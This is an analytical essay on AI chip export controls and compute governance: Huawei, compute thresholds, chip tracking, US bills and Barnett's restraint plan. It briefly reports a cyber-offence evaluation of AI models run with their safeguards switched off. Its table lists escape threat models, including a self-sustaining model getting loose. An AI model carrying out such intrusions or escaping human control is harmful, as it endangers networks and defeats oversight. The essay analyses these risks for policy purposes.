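DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than a lack of money. In late 2025 DeepSeek acknowledged that its V3.2 model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models, and attributed this to using less training compute. DeepSeek has an obvious reason to blame chips for its models' weaknesses, but the explanation is consistent with scaling laws.

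DeepSeek has been training its V5 model on Huawei's chips, according to people familiar with the matter. If V5 performs nearly as well as the best American models, it will be the best evidence so far that Chinese chips can handle large-scale training, though it would not show that Huawei can supply the whole industry.

Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. A lag that short sounds like evidence against the controls, but it can hide a large difference in computing power. If effective compute at the frontier grows 15-fold a year, as in the frozen-hardware example, seven months of growth is almost fivefold:

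15^(7/12) ≈ 4.9

Distillation from American models may also have shortened the lag. If so, the lag would be longer on tasks where those models' outputs help less.

Tests of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, suggest that the gap between it and American models depends on the task. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint British and American assessment from July 2026 in which models tried to break into a simulated corporate network. Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps and the strongest finished six or seven times in ten. In a separate test of 41 flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 could not use any of them to run its own code, while the best closed models used about 20. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so ordinary customers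 would have seen a smaller difference.

### Whether the controls help Huawei

Nvidia has long argued that restrictions push Chinese customers towards Huawei, and according to The Tech Portal, it lobbied against the limits on remote access. A company that can't rent Nvidia chips has to write its software for Huawei's, and Huawei uses the revenue to design its next chip. Over ten years this could leave China with a chip industry that doesn't depend on the United States.

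Supporters of the controls answer that shortages of memory and chipmaking machines limit Huawei more than a lack of customers does. The disagreement depends largely on whether Huawei could make more chips if it had more orders. If it can make only 500,000 accelerators and Chinese companies want two million, Nvidia could sell 500,000 H200s in China and Huawei would still sell everything it makes. China would then have twice as many accelerators. If Huawei had idle production lines instead, each Nvidia sale might replace one of Huawei's.

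The evidence from 2026 favours the first case. Tencent said that Chinese companies would have less advanced computing power, and insiders said smuggled clusters could not meet demand. With a shortage that severe, allowing more Nvidia chips into China would mainly increase China's computing power in the short run.

The long-term effect of the controls is harder to judge. Huawei's engineers learn from customers who have no alternative, and revenue from those sales can fund new factories. China was subsidising chipmaking well before 2022, though, and it discouraged purchases of the H20 when the United States allowed them, so it would probably have kept trying to replace American chips even without the controls. Hindustan Times still puts China at least ten years behind in making the best chips.

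Comparing China before and after 2022 can't isolate the effect of the controls, because China's subsidies and the AI boom grew in the same years as the restrictions, and no comparable country can serve as a baseline. American companies also spend much more. Alibaba's capital spending rose 60% in the third quarter of 2026, to only $7.6 billion, while large technology companies were set to spend more than $730 billion over the year. Chinese companies might have trailed in computing power even with unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips, but they might also have spent more if they could have bought them.

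The rules changed too often for anyone to isolate their effects. Between April 2025 and January 2026, the US government restricted exports of the H20, allowed them again, and then made it possible to export the H200.

### Why controls on machines last longer

A ban on accelerators affects buyers within months, because they need new chips every year. It is also relatively easy to evade, because a server with eight accelerators fits on a pallet, thousands of companies trade in these servers, and renting one requires only an internet connection. If the United States lifted the ban, China could start buying again immediately, although the general shortage would limit its purchases.

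Controls on chipmaking machines take years to have much effect, since machines already in China keep working. Chinese companies also bought heavily before the rules tightened, and China accounted for about half of ASML's machine sales in the first half of 2024. But an EUV machine weighs well over 100 tonnes and needs parts and engineers from ASML, so nobody can smuggle one in and run it. Even if the Netherlands allowed sales, a Chinese chipmaker would have to wait for a machine and then learn to use it at scale.

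Controls on chipmaking machines are better at slowing Chinese chip production in the 2030s than at slowing the next Chinese AI model. These controls could eventually lose their effect. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype machine that produced extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light but had not yet made working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took about two decades to develop its EUV machines, but the Chinese team can copy a machine that it knows works.

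Restricting chip exports gives Chinese customers a reason to buy from Huawei, while restricting exports of chipmaking machines and memory limits how many chips Huawei can sell them. Without the limits on machines and memory, the chip restrictions would be much more likely to build Huawei up into a rival.

China can retaliate against either kind by withholding minerals, as it did with gallium and germanium in 2024.

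### Licences for the models themselves

In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to AI models as well as chips. It ordered Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a briefing that month by the law firm Mayer Brown, which says that Commerce authorised release to specific trusted partners.

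In November the US government seemed to move the other way when it repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, which removed a general licence requirement for the weights of advanced models. The repeal does not necessarily affect an order addressed to one company, so the government may still control particular models without a general rule.

Export licensing can stop the use of a hosted model faster than it can stop the use of chips. A Chinese company that loses access to new accelerators can keep using the ones it owns for years, but users of a hosted model lose access as soon as the developer switches it off. Licensing a model works only while the developer keeps the weights private. Once a company such as Moonshot publishes its weights, anyone with enough chips can run the model, and no government can recall the copies.

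## Governing AI through the supply of compute

Governments can't recall published weights, but somebody has to make, ship, house and power every accelerator that runs them. Sastry and colleagues build the case for compute governance on this difference. They name four properties that make compute easier to govern than data, algorithms or finished models:

- It is detectable, because a large training run needs thousands of chips and a lot of power.
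- It is excludable, because a supplier can refuse to deliver a chip.
- It is quantifiable, because people can count chips and the operations they perform.
- Few firms supply it.

Governments could use these properties to see who is developing what (visibility), to influence who gets compute and for what purpose (allocation), and to make developers follow rules (enforcement). Sastry and colleagues give four examples of each, including an international chip registry for visibility and a joint project between several countries for allocation. Their examples for enforcement include chips that can connect to only a limited number of others, and large training runs that start only when several parties approve. They disagree among themselves about which of these ideas are desirable.

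### How the four properties have held up

Compute is still easy to detect at the largest sites, which outside analysts already track by satellite. A campus that draws a gigawatt is hard to hide, but a cluster of about 758 H100s, the threshold for the November 2026 US rule on rented chips, draws only about 1 MW and looks like any other small data centre.

Finding a data centre also doesn't reveal what its chips are doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation, and that nobody has published a false-alarm rate for this method. Cloud companies can do better with their own records of how customers use the chips. In tests, software analysing such records recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, though nobody was trying to disguise it. Even at that accuracy, half of the software's alarms could be false. If one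 job in 20 is AI training and the software misclassifies 5% of training jobs and 5% of other jobs, then among 10,000 jobs it would correctly flag 475 training runs and wrongly flag 475 other jobs.

Export controls have shown that governments can restrict who buys AI chips, but only partly. China has far less compute than the United States, though smugglers and overseas data centres have supplied some of what the controls were meant to block. Such controls also work mainly on new chips, not on those already installed.

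Compute is easy to count only for whoever runs the chips. The EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on figures that developers report, and none can check them independently. Outside estimates are too rough to replace those figures. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute from test scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so a model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP could easily appear to have used anywhere from 3.6 × 10^25 to 1.8 × 10^26.

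The supply of leading chips is still very concentrated, as Akimitsu's index shows. China is the main exception. Huawei's accelerators now come largely from Chinese factories, which would be outside any scheme that relied on TSMC's records. Their output is small, but it will probably grow.

### Compute thresholds in law

A compute threshold applies a legal duty to any model trained with more than a set number of operations. The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP. Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching it or learning that they will. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and a developer can argue that its model poses no such risk despite exceeding the threshold.

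California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP of training compute, and its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. These laws require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but don't limit how much compute anyone may use.

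The United States has no federal threshold of this kind. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. It also covered operators of clusters with fast internal networks and more than 10^20 operations per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites the order as proof that such reporting is workable. That is fair as far as filing the reports goes, but nobody tested whether they were accurate.

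Congress may return to the subject in 2027. Lau, Frame and colleagues write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, a federal AI bill, to add audits of AI systems that help build new models. Her version would override only weaker state laws.

### How a threshold erodes

A fixed threshold covers less each year, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, and the compute needed for it falls threefold a year. After four years:

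10^26 / 3^4 = 10^26 / 81 ≈ 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP

A training run of that size is well below both the Californian and the European thresholds. The next table shows how many H100s it would take to do the run in 100 days at 40% utilisation, and adds estimates for slower and faster algorithmic progress.

| Fall in compute needed per year | FLOP needed after four years | H100s needed for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
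| No progress | 10^26 | 29,000 |
| 2.1-fold | 5.1 × 10^24 | 1,500 |
| 3-fold | 1.2 × 10^24 | 360 |
| 10-fold | 10^22 | 3 |

At 60-fold a year, the top of the range Barnett quotes, a single H100 could train the model in about five hours. That is hard to believe, so projecting the fastest catch-up rates over several years is risky. Even the threefold rate may be too high for small developers, because some algorithmic gains appear only in large training runs.

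People who agree that compute thresholds go out of date disagree about which way to move them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP, while Barnett argues that thresholds will have to come down. The two proposals serve different purposes, and no single threshold can serve both for long. A regulator who wants to examine each year's most advanced models should raise the threshold as frontier training runs grow, or it will soon cover dozens of ordinary models too. But keeping a particular capability out of circulation requires lowering the threshold over time, because improved algorithms let developers reach that capability with less compute.

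California requires yearly recommendations on whether to update its definitions, and the European Commission can change the EU's threshold, but neither law has a formula for updating these automatically.

Erosion does less harm if governments use the time before a capability spreads. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argued in 2023 that developers with the most compute will usually discover a dangerous capability first, which gives everyone else some warning. If a frontier model is good at finding software flaws, for example, companies can use it to fix their software before cheaper models can find the same flaws. This works less well against biological weapons, because defences such as vaccines can take years to develop and distribute.

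### Inference and training across several sites

A training threshold doesn't count the extra compute that reasoning models use at inference. The EU's calculation includes compute used to improve a model before release, such as generating synthetic training data, but not the compute customers use to run it later. A model below the threshold might therefore become dangerous if someone runs it for long enough.

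Barnett replies that dangerous amounts of inference may need large clusters, which a regulator would already be monitoring. This is convincing for a million AI agents working at once, but much less so for a model that needs only a few chips and a week to do harm.

Developers can also spread a training run over several sites. This makes the run harder to notice, though it doesn't change its legal status in Europe or California, where the laws count operations wherever they take place. Linked campuses owned by one large company are still easy to find. Oversight would weaken far more if developers could train a frontier model on many small clusters that no regulator was watching.

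Researchers at leading companies and smaller groups continue to publish better methods for this. Barnett suggests limiting the total memory of unmonitored clusters or lowering the size at which monitoring begins. Internet providers could also look for unusual data traffic, though he warns that skilled developers might evade detection. All these measures would bring more ordinary users under supervision.

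### Tracking chips after they leave the factory

Most proposals for checking what developers report depend on knowing where the chips are. Few of them are law yet.

| Instrument | Status in early December 2026 | What it needs from the supply chain |
|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds and reporting | In force in the EU and California | Accurate records from developers or data centres |
| Customer checks by cloud firms | Required in effect for large rentals abroad under the November US rule | Operators who know who owns their customers |
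| International chip registry | Proposal | Serial numbers from a few packaging plants, then records of every resale and disposal |
| Location verification | Nvidia has announced a requirement for some customers; a US bill is pending | Chips that can prove their identity |
| Monitored data centres | Proposal | Chips gathered in a small number of large sites |

Location verification can work by timing a signal. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, which signs its reply with a secret key stored in its hardware. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the reply time sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

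greatest possible distance = 200 km per ms × round-trip time / 2

If a chip responds to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 3 milliseconds, it is at most 300 kilometres away and can't be in China. Network delays can only make the chip seem farther away than it is.

*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines how well these methods work and what they cost. It found signal timing to be the cheapest, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026). Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites CSET's estimate that signal timing is accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which of two neighbouring data centres it is in. Signal timing also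 can't show who is using the chip, so it doesn't address rentals, and a well-resourced state might be able to fake a chip's location.

The industry has disagreed about whether chip tracking is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia's staff told him privately that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and Foster co-sponsors the bill that would impose the requirements.

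Nvidia's later actions support his account. On 30 November it announced that it would require its location tool, Fleet Intelligence, for neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States, but gave no start date. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, probably less than 1% of the world's AI computing power. Voltgrid News reports that the chips' signed self-reports work only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Older H100s would need another method.

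### The American chip bills

The Chip Security Act, which Foster co-sponsors, would legally require location checks or similar measures for advanced chips sent abroad. A House committee passed it 42–0 in March 2026, in a version that did not force companies to install location tracking or remote shutdown, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*. The Commerce Department could instead accept inspections or company declarations.

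Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's text calls only for "periodic" inspections and gives Commerce up to a year to impose the requirement. The point about inspections is good because a smuggler who knows when inspectors are coming can have the right chips in place that day.

*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China* (Eastland, 2026) reports that on 3 December the last of the lawmakers whose approval was needed agreed to attach this bill and two others to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the measures are likely to become law, but they had not done so by early December.

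The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and restrict remote access to them. Eastland describes the ban as lasting at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe it as permanent. The Match Act would press allies to tighten controls on chipmaking machines and then apply American rules to foreign suppliers. A separate bill on remote access passed the House in January but stalled in the Senate, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*.

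Informants could provide information that location data can't, because an employee may know who is really renting a cluster even when every chip is where it should be. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that the Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines that result from their information.

None of these measures would let an official switch off a smuggled chip. Foster plans to propose such a power in 2027, under which each advanced chip would have to verify a licence before it could operate.

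### Why better hardware controls may arrive late

Several research groups have proposed chips that count their own operations, which would let inspectors check a training run without relying on the developer's figures. The extra circuits would be small. One design uses 10,000 security blocks of up to 40,000 transistors each, or about 0.5% of the transistors in an H100. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no working prototype and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then another four years before enough of the new chips are in use.

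If chipmakers started in 2027, the meters would be widespread between about mid-2032 and 2035. If algorithmic progress cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP in 2027 would take 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP by mid-2032 and 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP by 2035. About 70 H100s could supply the first amount in 100 days, and about four could supply the second. The meters would therefore come too late to stop anyone from reproducing the models of 2027, though they would still help to oversee the frontier models of the 2030s.

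The paper sensibly suggests aiming for chips that show evidence of tampering, rather than chips that nobody can tamper with. Nuclear inspectors use seals in the same way. A determined state can break a seal, but the inspectors will see that it was broken.

### Which losses governments could reverse

Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before deciding whether to do so. His plan for restraint would ban training runs above a set size, move all but small clusters into monitored data centres and track every new chip. It would also restrict research that makes the limits easier to evade. Countries would inspect one another, and people could keep using existing models. Barnett lists 15 ways this plan could become unworkable.

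| How hard to reverse | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Developers learn to defeat monitoring; AI companies gain too much political influence; states refuse inspections; nobody enforces the rules |
| Difficult | Governments lose track of existing chips or new production; training spreads over small sites; limits on research fail; society comes to depend on AI; world politics makes agreement harder |
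| Almost impossible | Algorithms keep improving; new methods need far less compute; someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model; its weights get out; a model that can survive without human help gets loose |

These ratings are Barnett's own judgements, but the general pattern is sensible. A state that refuses inspections can later accept them, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they agreed to inspect each other's nuclear sites, but nobody can make researchers forget an algorithm. It is also impossible to prove that every copy of a model has been deleted, because training spreads copies across many chips.

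Losing track of chips could matter even if governments found nearly all of them. The world probably had roughly 40 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2026. If governments found 99% of them and someone linked the missing 400,000, those chips could do 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, nearly three times the compute used for Grok 4.

Barnett writes that a wide spread of hardware "might be effectively irreversible." His own rating of "difficult" is less pessimistic and seems more accurate, because AI chips eventually wear out. If governments control new production, the chips they have lost track of gradually stop mattering. Monitoring a few dozen factories is also much easier than searching the world for chips already sold.

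Barnett wants governments to act early because he thinks nobody will recognise the point of no return until it has passed. That argument alone would justify acting at almost any time, so his case also depends on his claim that the first steps are cheap. Tracking new chips probably is cheap, but keeping chipmaking concentrated could be very expensive if production in Taiwan were disrupted.

### Oversight against resilience

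Barnett calls the concentration of chipmaking an asset that governments should preserve. He wants them to keep chipmaking machines out of countries unlikely to accept inspections later. Governments that subsidise chip factories want chipmaking to be less concentrated, because they remember past chip shortages and know that a blockade of Taiwan could stop most of the world's supply of new AI chips.

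Making the AI supply chain more secure conflicts with oversight only for some inputs. More suppliers of gallium, helium or transformers would make AI production safer from interruption without making chips harder to track, because nobody uses these inputs to count accelerators. Oversight depends mainly on chip factories, packaging plants, high-bandwidth memory and EUV machines. Similarly, a helium reserve doesn't weaken oversight, but a secret reserve of accelerators could supply a hidden training run.

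Even for chip factories, resilience and oversight have different requirements. Resilience depends on factories being far enough apart that one war or earthquake can't stop them all, while oversight depends on owners who keep good records and governments that let inspectors in. TSMC's factories in Arizona and Japan make the chip supply more resilient without weakening oversight much, because the same company keeps the records.

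Suppose Taiwan makes 90% of leading AI chips. If production moved to five countries with 20% each, losing one country's output would cut the supply of new chips by 20% instead of 90%. Inspectors would have more factories to visit, but still only a few dozen. Spreading factories among states that accept inspection could therefore largely protect the chip supply while keeping inspection practical.

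The arrangement would be weakest if one of those states withdrew. A country that left today would have almost no leading chips of its own, but in the example it would keep a fifth of world output, or about five million H100 equivalents a year at the rate of additions estimated for 2026. It would still need parts and service from ASML, memory from other members and film from Ajinomoto, so the others could slow it down. But a country with a complete chip industry could withstand any foreign cut-off, including one meant to enforce the agreement, so full national self-sufficiency conflicts with international oversight.

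Governments would also have to agree to inspections early, because they have a strong reason to accept them while waiting for their first EUV machine and much less reason afterwards. Pax Silica already includes many of the countries that could host new factories, but its declaration contains no binding commitments on inspections.

China is the harder problem because it is building its own chip industry, partly in response to US restrictions on its access to chipmaking machines. Tighter controls such as the Match Act may keep production concentrated for longer, but they also give China more reason to develop machines that foreign inspectors can't trace. Barnett thinks that restraint would require an agreement between the United States and China, and inspections limited to American allies would leave out China, whose hidden production the allies would worry about most.

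### Who controls the chips, and who goes without

Whoever can deny chips to a dangerous developer can also deny them to a rival company or a political opponent. Sastry and colleagues list concentrated power among the main risks of compute governance, along with threats to privacy and leaks of commercial secrets. Barnett's proposals would increase the risk of concentrated power. To keep chips easy to find, he suggests restricting chip purchases by small buyers and having them rent from large cloud companies instead, which would give those companies more say over who can develop AI.

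Sastry and colleagues suggest several safeguards:

- leave small amounts of compute and non-AI chips out of the rules;
- use monitoring that reveals as little as possible about customers' work;
- use compute controls only for risks serious enough to justify restrictions in advance;
- review regularly which technologies the rules cover;
- give people procedural protections, such as a right of appeal.

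Exempting small users would protect almost everyone from surveillance today. But this exemption would also be the first to come under pressure, because algorithmic progress makes dangerous capabilities achievable on smaller clusters. A government would then have to monitor many more people or accept that compute rules no longer cover those capabilities.

Countries with little compute have a different objection. Most AI compute is in the United States and China, so a system built around those two would let them write the rules for everyone else. Advocates can offer guaranteed access to foreign data centres in return, but such a guarantee can be worth little. In June 2026, customers outside the United States lost access to Anthropic's two best models overnight on American orders.

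Haydn Belfield, one of Sastry's co-authors, has proposed a chip agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Most members of that treaty gave up nuclear weapons and accepted inspections in return for promised access to civilian nuclear technology. Many countries have since complained that the nuclear powers kept their weapons and were slow to share the technology. A chip agreement would probably face the same complaint unless it gave members some computing power that no single government could switch off, perhaps in data centres on their own territory that inspectors could visit.
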